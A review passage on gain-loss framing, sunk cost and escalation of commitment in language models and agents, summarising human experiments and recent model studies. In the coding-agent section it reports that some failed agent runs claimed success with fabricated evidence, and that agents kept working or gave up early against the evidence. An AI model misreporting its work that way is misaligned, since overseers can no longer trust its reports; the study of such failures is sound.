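*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) is a closer test of the classic effect. Six models were given four scenarios with 600 units at risk: people in a disease outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, pieces of equipment in a storm and hectares of forest in a wildfire. The sure option saved a third of the units, while the gamble saved all or none. In two scenarios, the gamble had a one in three chance of saving everything, so the options were equal on average. In the other two, the chance was between 10 and 50 percent. Each scenario had a gain version and a loss version, and the models answered without extended reasoning.

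In some runs, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven information cards before choosing. The cards covered matters such as each option's cost, timing and worst case. The table shows how often each model chose the sure option when no cards were available, and how the gap between the two wordings changed when they were. The gaps are in percentage points and were calculated from unrounded figures.

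| Model | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |

Without cards, all six models shifted towards the gamble when the options were worded as losses, as people do. In the original disease problem, the gap between the two wordings was 50 points. These results are closer to the human framing effect than any in Ge and colleagues' study, partly because no option was clearly better.

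The cards usually narrowed the gap, but there are several possible reasons. They described the outcomes both as kept and as lost, which can remove the kind of ambiguity Mandel studied. Most of the added details also counted against the gamble, so they may have pushed models towards the sure option without making them less sensitive to wording. The prompts with cards also had an extra step in which the model picked the cards, and this alone may have changed the answers.

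For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from one version, in which the sure option was that 400 people would die for certain. The gain version said only that 200 would be saved, and Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge that the two may not read as exactly equivalent. The models may also have recognised the famous problem. Even when the facts and the gain or loss wording stayed the same, rephrasing the sentences changed the gap without cards by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model, so a single vignette is a poor guide to how much framing affects a model.

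The study also included 198 students, who could open up to four cards. When they opened at most one card, they chose the sure option 69 percent of the time under gain wording and 49 percent under loss wording. However, they always saw the outbreak and fund scenarios first, worded as gains, and then the storm and wildfire scenarios, worded as losses. The difference may come from the topics or from fatigue, so it cannot show whether the models were more or less sensitive to the wording than people.

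### When the choice stays the same but the probability moves

The decision model Jev selects the option to which it gives the highest probability. As in its sunk cost test, framing changed those probabilities more than the choices. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Jev chose the sure option in the disease problem in all 500 responses under gain wording and in 97 percent under loss wording, but the average probability it gave to the gamble was 34 percentage points higher under loss wording. The reported confidence scores imply that this probability rose from about 5 percent to about 40 percent, still too low to change most choices.

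This matters when software acts on the probability. Suppose a system carries out Jev's choice automatically if its probability is at least 80 percent, and otherwise refers the case to a person. The sure option's probability would average about 95 percent under gain wording and about 60 percent under loss wording. At those averages, the system would act automatically under gain wording and refer the case to a person under loss wording, even though the preferred option is the same.

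The effect did not appear in an edited version of the problem, where Jev chose the sure option in all 1,000 responses and loss wording lowered the probability of the gamble by about 11 points. The human-like shift in the original may therefore be partly due to its familiar text, although one edited scenario is not enough to establish this.

### The subject of the scenario

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) found that the subject of a scenario could strengthen, remove or reverse the usual pattern. Each scenario offered a sure 0.5 points, a 50 percent chance of 1 point or a 25 percent chance of 2 points, so all three options had an expected value of 0.5 points. In the loss versions, the points usually represented losses prevented or territory secured. Payne ran each version 25 times with each of GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended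 reasoning.

Payne scored the three options 0, 1 and 2, from least to most risky, and subtracted the average score under gain wording from the average under loss wording. A positive result means more risk taking under loss wording.

| Scenario | Range across the five models |
|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.40 to +1.84 |
| Border dispute | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.23 to +0.44 |
| Border dispute, in French | −0.16 to +0.45 |
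| Trade route | −0.36 to +0.08 |
| Business merger | −0.24 to +0.12 |
| Career change | −0.60 to −0.37 |

In the championship game, the riskiest play was chosen 86 percent of the time in the loss version and 1 percent in the gain version, across all models. In the career scenario, the models took the guaranteed job 87 percent of the time in the loss version and 42 percent in the gain version. Payne concludes that models have learned different risk-taking habits from the language of different fields.

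The gain and loss versions also differ in their facts. In the gain version of the championship game, the score is tied with two minutes left, and in the loss version the team is 15 points behind. Preventing half a point is worth almost nothing to a team that far behind, and GPT-4o gave this as a reason for taking the risk. In the loss version of the career scenario, the user's industry is collapsing, which makes a guaranteed job more valuable. Many of the models' choices are sensible responses to these circumstances. The results show that risk taking depends on the situation, but they are weak evidence that it depends on the description alone.

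Extended reasoning made no systematic difference in Payne's scenarios. The o3 model calculated expected values in about 85 percent of its answers to the geopolitical scenarios and still took more risk in most of the loss versions. This need not contradict Ge and colleagues' findings, because in their pairs the calculation identified a better option. In Payne's scenarios, all three options had the same expected value, so the models had to choose on some other basis.

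Payne then removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same options in mathematical notation, with a starting point either at or below a reference level. When the models could call the options equally good, o3 did so in all 200 runs and GPT-4o in 196. This result is weaker than it looks because the prompt defined the value of each change as equal to its size. That definition rules out loss aversion and makes the starting point irrelevant, so a model only had to apply it to find the options equally good.

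When Payne required a single choice, both models chose the sure option in every valid answer, whatever the starting point. Payne interprets this as an aversion to variance, and o3 wrote in one answer that the risk-free option was a natural way to break the tie. In Marks and Vollberg's experiment, GPT-5 nano also tended to choose the sure option when there was a tie. But Payne's mathematical prompts always listed the sure option first, so a tendency to pick the first of several equally good options would have produced the same result.

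## Sunk cost and escalation of commitment in a single decision

When a language model makes a single decision about a failing project, the money already spent usually has little effect on its choice. The most striking exceptions come from one experiment. A model kept funding a failing division after discussing the decision with a second model, or when playing an executive with a personal stake in the division, but neither result isolates the effect of the money already spent.

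### The rule and its exceptions

Suppose a company has spent £9 million on a product. Finishing it will cost another £3 million, and sales will then bring in £2 million. The company will have lost £9 million if it stops and 9 + 3 − 2 = £10 million if it continues, so continuing is worse by £1 million. This difference would be the same if the company had already spent nothing or £90 million, because that money is gone either way and only future costs and benefits should affect the decision.

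Under the same rule, a company should sometimes finish a project that it should never have started. If the remaining cost were £1 million, the company should finish, because it would lose £8 million overall instead of £9 million. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, give the example of Thomas Edison, whose lamp factory was running below capacity in the 1880s. He raised output by 25 percent, which added only 2 percent to production costs, and sold the extra lamps in Europe for less than their full average cost. The sales made money because most of that cost was already sunk.

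Past spending can still matter to a decision if it changes future costs or benefits. For example, finishing a half-built bridge takes less money than building a new one, and a company that switches to another project may have to pay for the switch.

Past spending also carries information. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes an argument by McAfee and colleagues that the amount spent is irrelevant only in a special case, where the chance that the next payment completes the project never changes. If each further £1 million has an 8 percent chance of completing a product worth £10 million, it returns £0.8 million on average, so a company should stop however much it has already spent. But in many projects, each payment raises the chance that the next one will complete the work.

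In other cases, failure is a reason to give up. A company might be drilling at a site with an even chance of holding ore worth £12 million. Each attempt costs £1 million and has a 20 percent chance of finding the ore if it is there. The first attempt succeeds with probability 0.10 and is worth £1.2 million on average. After two failures, the next attempt succeeds with probability 0.078 and is worth £0.94 million on average, which is less than it costs, so the company should stop.

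A project with poor prospects may also be worth keeping open for a while. Suppose finishing would gain £6 million with probability 0.25 and lose £6 million otherwise, and a £1 million trial would reveal the outcome in advance. Finishing without the trial loses £3 million on average. Running the trial and finishing only if the result is favourable gains an average of 0.25 × 6 − 1 = £0.5 million. McAfee and colleagues point out that a large early loss can be a sign that returns vary widely, and wider variation makes the option to learn more before deciding more valuable.

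Finally, stopping can damage a reputation. A manager who abandons a project admits a mistake, and may protect a career by continuing at the employer's expense. This can be rational for the manager even though it is wasteful for the company. According to the same essay, British officials privately regarded the Concorde airliner as a commercial disaster, but political and legal obstacles kept the British and French governments from withdrawing.

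### What a clean test holds fixed

Because of these exceptions, a test should vary the amount already spent while keeping the remaining cost, the value of the result and the chance of success the same. The chooser should also have the same information and the same reputation to protect in both versions.

*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* also describes an experiment by Maestripieri and Alleva in which how fiercely mother mice defended their pups depended on the number left to protect rather than on past effort. Mothers with eight pups defended them against an intruder more fiercely than mothers with four. Some mothers had cared for eight pups for days, but the researchers removed four of them a few hours before the intruder arrived. Despite their greater past effort, these mothers were no more aggressive than those that had only ever cared for four.

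Tests of the sunk cost effect vary how much someone has already spent, while tests of escalation of commitment often keep that amount fixed and vary whether the chooser made the original decision to spend it.

### What people do

In Arkes and Blumer's best-known question, an airline company has invested $10 million in a plane that radar cannot detect. When the project is 90 percent complete, a rival starts selling a faster, more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 (85 percent) said they would spend the last of the research money to finish the plane. In another version, the company had spent nothing and an employee suggested using its last $1 million to build such a plane. Only 10 of 60 students (17 percent) agreed.

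The two versions differ in more than the sunk cost, because about $1 million completes an expensive plane in the first but has to pay for a whole plane in the second. Arkes and Blumer therefore tried a version in which the new plane would cost $10 million, and again 10 of 60 students agreed. This made the planes more comparable, but it also made the remaining cost ten times as large. Students told of the earlier investment also gave the plane a better chance of financial success, 41 percent on average against 34 percent, so part of the effect may come from greater optimism.

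A smaller question avoids these problems. Students imagined buying two identical TV dinners, one for $3 and the other for $5, then having to throw one away. Most (66 of 89) had no preference, but 21 chose to eat the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 one. The price could not affect the meal, though students lost nothing by preferring either dinner.

The often-repeated ski trip question is weaker evidence. It asked students to imagine that they had bought a $100 trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. Of 61 students, 54 percent chose Michigan. But when Arkes and Blumer made the trip a free prize and stated the two values, 51 percent of 86 students chose Michigan. These students had spent nothing, so they may have assumed the more expensive trip was better, despite what the question said. In a later run of the original question,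 about a third chose Michigan, whether or not they had studied economics.

Arkes and Blumer also ran a field experiment with real money, giving a discount to randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets. In the first half of the season, buyers who paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 for those with discounts of $2 and $7. The groups did not differ significantly in the second half. The experiment gives only modest support for a sunk cost effect, because it had just 54 buyers and used one-sided tests. More recently, *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* describes the evidence from actual behaviour as limited and inconsistent, although surveys have documented the effect well.

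Barry Staw's 1976 experiment tested whether being responsible for an investment affects how much more money people put into it. Business students divided research money between two divisions of a company after learning whether the division chosen for an earlier investment had done well or badly. Some students had made the earlier investment themselves, while others took over after someone else had made it. Students put the most money into the earlier choice when they had made it themselves and it had failed.

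### Whose money was it?

Arkes and Blumer think people continue because stopping would mean admitting that they wasted the earlier money. In one of their questions, this dislike of waste led people to spend too little. When the owner of a printing company had just bought delivery trucks, 77 percent of students would have bought a bankrupt competitor's better press for $10,000. When the owner had just bought a new press, only 53 percent would have, although the competitor's press offered the same percentage improvement over the one in use.

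Prospect theory offers another explanation. Suppose someone with a free ticket values a football game just enough to endure a snowstorm to see it. If the storm is as bad as losing $12, the 1992 value function values it at −20.0, so the game is worth +20.0. If the person had instead paid $12 for the ticket, staying at home would have a value of −20.0. Going would combine the ticket and storm into a $24 loss, worth −36.9, and the game would bring the total to −16.9. Going is now better because the storm adds less pain to an existing loss than it would cause alone. This result depends on adding the storm to the ticket price but valuing the game separately.

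The explanations differ in what they predict when someone else has paid:

| Explanation | Own spending | Someone else's spending |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding waste | Strong effect | Weaker effect |
| Justifying one's own decision | Effect if the chooser made the decision | No effect |
| Prospect theory | Effect if the chooser still counts the loss | Effect only if the chooser takes on the other person's loss |
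| Pleasing the person who paid | No effect | Stronger for friends, or when the payer is watching |

Arkes and Blumer tested the role of personal involvement by describing the airline in the third person. The share willing to finish the plane fell from 85 to 64 percent, but the share willing to start a new plane also fell, from 17 to 5 percent. The gap between the two shares therefore shrank only from 69 to 58 points, and they drew no firm conclusion.

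Christopher Olivola's *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* (2018) tested the effect of other people's spending more directly. Its eight experiments, with 6,076 participants, found that people also honour sunk costs that someone else has paid. In one scenario, described by the Association for Psychological Science in *How Other People's Investments Can Elicit the Sunk-Cost Fallacy*, the participant is full after a few bites of a rich cake worth $50. Either the participant or a friend bought it, and the buyer either paid $15 on sale or drove 45 minutes and paid $60. People were more likely to finish the $60 cake, whoever had bought it.

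The effect did not depend on whether the buyer was a friend or a stranger, or on whether the buyer would see the participant honour the cost. This counts against politeness as the main cause. Self-justification cannot explain the effect, because the participant had not made the purchase. A general dislike of waste fits better, but Olivola told Time that the reason is not entirely clear.

A language model has none of its own money at stake in these decisions. It may have made the earlier choice in the same conversation, but in many tests the prompt just tells the model that it made that choice. A human-like effect could therefore come from a general habit of letting past costs influence its choices, without any need to defend a decision of its own.

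### One model in four settings

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted Staw's task for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and ran it 6,500 times in four settings. In the first setting, which had 2,000 runs, the model acted as a financial executive. In half of the runs, it chose which of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products, would receive $10 million for research. In the other half, a predecessor had made that choice. The model then learned how the chosen division had performed over five years and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

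| Who made the first investment | Performance since | Average given to the same division |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Poor | $4.65 million |
| The model | Good | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | Poor | $5.18 million |
| A predecessor | Good | $14.19 million |

The model moved money away from failing divisions, and moved slightly more when it had made the first choice itself. This is the opposite of what Staw found in people. The responsibility condition also contained a warning that senior management was watching and that the model's job depended on sound judgement. The warning alone could account for the small difference. Because the first investment was always $10 million, the experiment did not test whether a larger sunk cost would have mattered.

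In the second setting, also with 2,000 runs, the model advised a vice president who had made the first investment and now proposed either to reinvest in the same division or to switch. After poor performance, the model supported reinvesting in none of 500 runs, which fits Barkett and colleagues' conclusion that the adviser showed little escalation. They also report 85.8 percent support for leaving a division that had done well and 12.6 percent for leaving one that had done badly. They count both as support for escalation, although leaving is the opposite of escalating, so the overall rate of 26 percent has no clear meaning.

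In the third setting, two models exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding. The first investment had gone badly in every run. The escalation rate was 46.2 percent in the 249 runs where one model was the vice president with the final say and the other was an assistant, and 99.2 percent in the 251 runs where they were peers who decided jointly.

Barkett and colleagues do not say how much money a division had to receive for a run to count as escalation. If the threshold was more than half, the contrast with the first setting is large, because a model there that had made a failing investment itself never gave that division more than $8 million of the $20 million. But the reported allocations are inconsistent. The average share for Consumer Products is 46.2 percent under the hierarchy and 99.2 percent among peers, exactly the same as the escalation rates. The overall average is reported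 as 48.7 percent, but it should be about 73 percent because the two groups are nearly equal in size.

The fourth setting combined several pressures in a single prompt. Over 2,000 runs, the model played a vice president of finance who had championed a declining division for more than two decades. The character had stock options that depended on the division, and faced a divorce, a child's college fees and the possible loss of the job. The model was asked to divide $50 million, and gave the declining division 69 percent on average and at least 60 percent in 97 percent of the runs.

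Many of these runs gave identical answers. The lower quartile and the median were both 64.61 percent, and the upper quartile and the maximum were both 83.60 percent, so at least a quarter of the answers must have been exactly 64.61 percent and about another quarter exactly 83.60 percent.

### Sunk cost, or playing along?

The history of the first investment was the same for the hierarchy and the peers, so past spending cannot explain the 53-point difference between them. The instructions about who decides must have caused it, perhaps because peers who have to decide jointly settle on whichever division one of them proposes first. Sunk costs might still contribute to the high rates in both groups, but showing that would require conversations in which the division had done well or nobody had invested before.

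The fourth setting is even further from a test of sunk cost. An executive whose options, job and reputation depend on a division has a private reason to fund it, even if the company would do better to stop. Barkett and colleagues also asked the model to weigh the choice as a leader confronting sunk costs and concerned about reputation and professional identity. A model that acts out this character convincingly will favour the division. They compared the result with an even split but did not run the same task without these pressures.

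Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the executive's biography and incentives the same and varying only how much the company had already invested. If the model still gave the division 69 percent when the past investment was zero, the role would explain the allocation.

The results still matter for anyone who deploys a model in such a role. An agent described in detail as loyal to one product, or a pair of agents that must agree before acting, may make poor investment decisions whatever the cause. But the remedy would be to change the role or the procedure for reaching agreement, since telling the agent to ignore sunk costs might do little.

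### Repeating the test on newer models

Broader sets of bias tests also include escalation, usually in a much simpler form. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, with 1,000 tests for each bias built from 200 management scenarios. In the escalation test, the model read about a past decision and evidence that it had been a mistake, then stated how far it intended to change that decision. In one version the model had made the decision, and in the other someone else had. The test varies responsibility for the decision, so it does not measure the effect of money spent.

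GPT-4o scored 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores mean a human-like bias. Escalation ranked 21st of the 30 biases across the 20 models. These models are now old. The scoring method also divides the difference between two answers by the larger one, so a one-point difference counts for much more at the bottom of the answer scale. Answers of 1 and 2 give a score of 0.50, but answers of 6 and 7 give only 0.14.

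Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, repeated five of the escalation scenarios with seven newer models, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3. Each model answered each version of a scenario ten times. The mean difference between versions was −0.070 of the whole answer scale, which is less than one step. Contrary to the human pattern, all seven models were slightly more willing to change a decision described as their own than one described as someone else's. With only five scenarios, the result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Longer reasoning did not reliably change it.

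The effect is in the same direction as the small difference in Barkett and colleagues' first setting. Some reluctance to overturn another person's decision can be sensible, because that person may have had reasons that the prompt leaves out, so the effect need not be a bias.

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also reran tests from Malberg and colleagues' set on three older models. They describe the set as covering sunk costs, but their main results combine several judgement biases. Where researchers have varied past spending directly, the effects have mostly been small. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* found none in gpt-oss-120B, and notes that Pagliaro found weak to negligible effects in eight models. In all of these tests, the prompt summarises a situation and the model gives one answer. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* instead had models continue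 from a record of unsuccessful searches, and found that most were less likely to change strategy.

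## Sunk costs when an agent works through many steps

Models mostly ignore past spending when they answer single questions, but agents often stay with a failing approach long after they have enough evidence to stop. Past effort is one possible reason. Another is that the agent's earlier steps remain in the text the model reads before each new step, which can lead it to repeat the same approach. Some agents instead give up too early, after a short-lived error.

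### How earlier steps steer the next one

After each action an agent takes, a program adds the result to the conversation, and the next request to the model contains this whole history. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) points out that an action's failure reaches the model only as text in that history.

Language models tend to continue a text in keeping with what came before. After ten searches about the same committee, an eleventh is a likely continuation, regardless of how much effort went into the first ten. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat a call that has just failed, cites earlier work on this tendency by Xu and colleagues, who found that the more often a sentence appears in the text, the more likely a model is to produce it again.

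Mistakes also carry over from earlier steps to later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes an experiment that planted errors in a model's record of a long task. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at the hundredth turn, and larger models were affected too. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives examples, including some from GPT-5.2, in which a model was misled by its own earlier replies, but these were selected and do not show how common the problem is.

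This carry-over depends on what the record contains, while a sunk cost effect depends on the resources already spent. The two are hard to separate in practice because each step that uses resources also adds text to the record. Mistakes can also persist outside the record. If an agent has damaged a file, deleting the conversation does not repair it, and *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that earlier experiments with planted errors had no environment where such damage could persist. An agent that keeps working on the damaged file may just be responding to the file's current state.

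### A dead end written into the history

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (November 2026), Xiao and Yu tested whether a record of failed work keeps agents on the wrong path. They generated 200 small collections of documents about fictional people and organisations, so that models could not answer from memory. One question asks which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead to the answer:

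1. The curator came from the Halcyon Observatory delegation.
2. Dagny Hollman led that delegation and served as curator.
3. Hollman left the observatory in 1951 and set up an organisation in Harrowgate.
4. Cobalt Laboratories opened in Harrowgate in 1951, with Hollman as founding director.

Another chain of documents leads from the organising committee through Ilsa Kalvane to Meridian Analytics, and never connects to the answer.

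The agent could search the collection, which returned up to three documents at a time, or open a document in full. It had 12 of these calls before it had to answer. Xiao and Yu compared three starting points:

- **No history:** The agent saw only the question.
- **Dead-end history:** The record already contained ten searches along the committee chain, presented as the agent's own, with the results that the search tool would have returned.
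- **Neutral history:** The record contained ten searches for unrelated documents from the same collection, with the same number of results and almost the same length.

The prefilled searches did not count towards the 12 calls. A strategy switch occurred if at least one of the agent's searches returned a page where most documents belonged to the productive chain. This measures whether the agent found the right line of inquiry, not whether it answered correctly.

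Let p0, pN and pD be the share of runs with a switch after no history, the neutral history and the dead-end history. The total effect of the dead-end history has two parts:

p0 − pD = (p0 − pN) + (pN − pD)

p0 − pN is the effect of a long history of any kind, and pN − pD is the additional effect of the dead end. Qwen3-Next, a conversational model from Alibaba, switched in 100 percent of runs with no history (p0), 87 percent with the neutral history (pN) and 23.5 percent with the dead-end history (pD). The long history therefore accounts for 13 percentage points of the 76.5-point drop, and the dead end accounts for the other 63.5.

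All the other models switched every time with no history and with the neutral history, so their entire fall came from the dead end:

| Model | Switched after neutral history | Switched after dead end | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
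| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |

The effect was statistically significant for every model except MiniMax M2.5, but it was usually modest. Opus 5 failed to switch in 30 of 200 runs, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 7 of 197. Without a history, every model found the productive chain every time, so the chain was easy to find, and the effect could be larger on harder problems.

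Xiao and Yu also tried dead ends of two and five steps. Qwen3-Next already switched much less often after two steps, while the other models showed smaller declines or none as the dead end grew longer. If accumulated effort were the main cause, the effect should grow with the amount of work the agent appears to have done. Qwen3-Next's early drop in switching fits better with a model that follows whatever lead it finds in its history.

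### Effort, evidence or instructions

Unlike the neutral history, the dead-end history contains wasted effort, but it also contains names to search for and leads towards a plausible wrong answer, Meridian Analytics. An agent that sees ten steps about the committee may reasonably infer that there was a reason to look there. With the neutral history, the agent has to find its own leads.

The dead-end record also closed with a request to continue the investigation from where the agent had left off. Taken literally, this means following the committee further, so the agent may have persisted partly because it was asked to. A cleaner test would hold the evidence fixed and vary only the effort, for example by having the agent find the same documents in either two searches or ten.

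People tend to commit more to a failing decision when they made it themselves. Xiao and Yu tested models for a similar effect by putting a summary of the same dead-end steps before the question, described either as the agent's own earlier work or as notes from a previous assistant. The wording made no detectable difference for any of the ten models, and for eight of them the results ruled out an effect of more than 5 points in either direction. Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less often when the work was attributed to another assistant, the opposite of what self-justification predicts, but this difference was not statistically significant.

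This counts against the idea that models persist to defend their own decisions. However, calling the work the agent's own is a weak substitute for having the agent choose it. Most models also switched nearly every time, even after the full dead-end history, which left little room for a difference to appear. Carry-over from the text and treating the dead end as evidence would each produce the same result with either label, so the comparison cannot separate those two explanations.

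In a further, exploratory test, nothing was prefilled and the agents entered the dead end themselves. The search tool favoured the dead-end chain for the first five searches and then worked normally. The results were weaker evidence of persistence, because many runs ended before a sixth search. Opus 5 reached a sixth search in almost every run and switched in 85 percent of those runs. Haiku 4.5 reached one in only 39 percent of runs and then switched about half the time. Qwen3-Next, the model most affected by the prefilled dead end, reached one in only 25 of 200 runs, but switched in 24 of them.

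A run may have ended early because the agent gave a confident wrong answer or used up its budget opening documents, rather than because it was reluctant to change course. These runs also had no matching neutral condition. The clearest evidence that dead ends hinder agents therefore comes from cases where the agents had not actually done the work themselves.

### Staying with a half-finished goal

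*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which players lose the progress they have built up if they switch. The player fills fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish, but each net can hold only one kind of animal. On every turn, the game offers a different amount of each kind. Choosing the same kind as before adds to the net, while choosing another kind empties the net before the new animals go in. Each full net earns a point.

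A partly filled net is a good reason to continue, because less remains to be done. Suppose a net needs 30 animals and already holds 18 crabs. If the game offers 3 crabs a turn, the net will be full in four turns. If the fish offer then rises to 10 a turn, the player could start again with fish and finish in three, so switching is better even though it discards 18 crabs. In the real game the offers keep changing, so it is harder to judge which choice is faster.

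The researchers calculated the advantage over future turns of switching at each point. They estimated how large that advantage had to be for a player to be equally likely to switch or stay. This indifference point is 0 for an ideal player, positive for one that persists too long and negative for one that switches too early. Each model played 40 times.

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when switching |
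|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people. GPT-5 persisted more and filled about two fewer nets. It chose well when it switched, so Molinaro and colleagues attribute the shortfall to its stronger persistence. Qwen3 32B filled even fewer nets, probably because it chose worse alternatives. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, switched too readily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing from the table because it abandoned a goal in only 10 of its 40 games, once in each.

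The study's main experiment suggests that some models repeat their choices even when they have no progress to lose. On each turn, the model picked one of six potions and guessed its recipe, and a failed attempt revealed only that the guessed recipe was wrong. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B picked the same potion as on the previous turn 93 to 94 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for people.

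GPT-5 succeeded 87 percent of the time and often repeated a recipe that worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only 7 percent of the time, yet it rarely changed its goal. No potion had more than 24 possible recipes, and the model had 144 attempts, so a methodical search would have found the right one. Asking models to reason step by step made Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B repeat their goals less often, but did not have this effect on GPT-5.

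### Coding and research agents that carry on

Coding agents also persist when they cannot succeed. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added obstacles to software repair tasks that agents could normally solve, such as making the source folder read-only. They defined in advance what evidence would show that an agent needed outside help. For the read-only folder, this was a refused edit followed by either a check of file ownership or a failed attempt to change the file permissions. Eight models worked on the tasks, with a limit of 80 steps.

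When the obstacle was permanent, the agents on average had enough evidence after 7.5 steps but made another 38.9 tool calls, and 34 percent of the runs continued to the limit. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra never reached the limit and made about 11 calls after they had enough evidence, while Kimi K2.5 reached the limit in most of its runs.

In a second condition, the agents also had a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it. They still needed about 7.5 steps to gather the evidence, so their effort up to that point was the same. But they then made only 17.5 further calls on average, and the share of runs that reached the limit fell to 6.7 percent.

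Past effort cannot explain this difference. The agents could already submit their work as unverified without the new tool, but the tool and its instructions made it clearer that stopping was acceptable. Chen and colleagues think that agents persist because their training rewards completed tasks, though they did not test this.

Persisting also does not always mean repeating the same approach. For *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by seven older models on command-line tasks. They identified the point after which each run never recovered, and classified what the agent mostly did from then on:

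| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% |
| Stopped soon afterwards | 18% | 4% |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% |

Repeating the same approach most closely resembles human escalation of commitment, but agents wasted more steps repairing the wrong problem. An agent that has misdiagnosed a problem may keep going only because it expects the next repair to work, regardless of the effort already spent. Zhao and colleagues also identified the point of no return in hindsight, so continuing past it was not always unreasonable at the time.

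Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed ones. However, a long run is not necessarily a failing one. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports that the relationship between length and success reverses depending on whether the comparison controls for the agent or for task difficulty.

Research agents can keep a weak approach for days. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. Their own AI reviewers never recommended accepting the papers, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent, so a lack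 of money did not stop them from starting again. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but the study covered too few projects to show how common this is.

### Giving up too early

An agent should usually retry after a dropped connection if repeating the action is safe, and should stop or find another route after a permanent failure. *When Tools Fail* (2026) tests both situations. In its examples, some models skipped a tool that would have worked on a second attempt, while others carried on with data they had flagged as corrupted.

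In *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models often abandoned tasks after temporary errors, a pattern they call "strategic defeatism". They gave models 47 tasks in simulated applications for messaging, shopping, travel and stock trading, where tools sometimes failed at random. The problem was most noticeable in GPT-5, listed as GPT-5.1 in the results. It completed 19 percent of the tasks, compared with 55 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 94 percent for people. It averaged 2.6 successful tool calls per task, while Gemini 3 Flash and people each averaged about 10. This low number is consistent with giving up early, though GPT-5.1 may have ended some tasks for other reasons.

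GPT-5 had persisted more than people in the fishing game, so a model's persistence in one task is a poor guide to its persistence in another. The history may also matter, since in the fishing game it mostly contained choices that had added to the net, whereas in the tool tasks it contained an error message.

Making it easier to stop can also cause agents to stop too soon. When Chen and colleagues added the handover tool, ten runs ended without any repair even though the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of these were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on tasks with temporary faults fell from 70.1 to 63.7 percent.

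A failed first experiment may reflect a programming error rather than a bad idea. *Agon* (2026) reports that its automated research system tends to drop an idea after a single negative result. Suppose an idea has a 50 percent chance of being right, and that a right idea fails its first test 60 percent of the time because of bugs, while a wrong one always fails. After one failure, the chance that the idea is right is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50) = 37.5 percent. If another test requires few resources and the idea would be valuable, the agent should try again.

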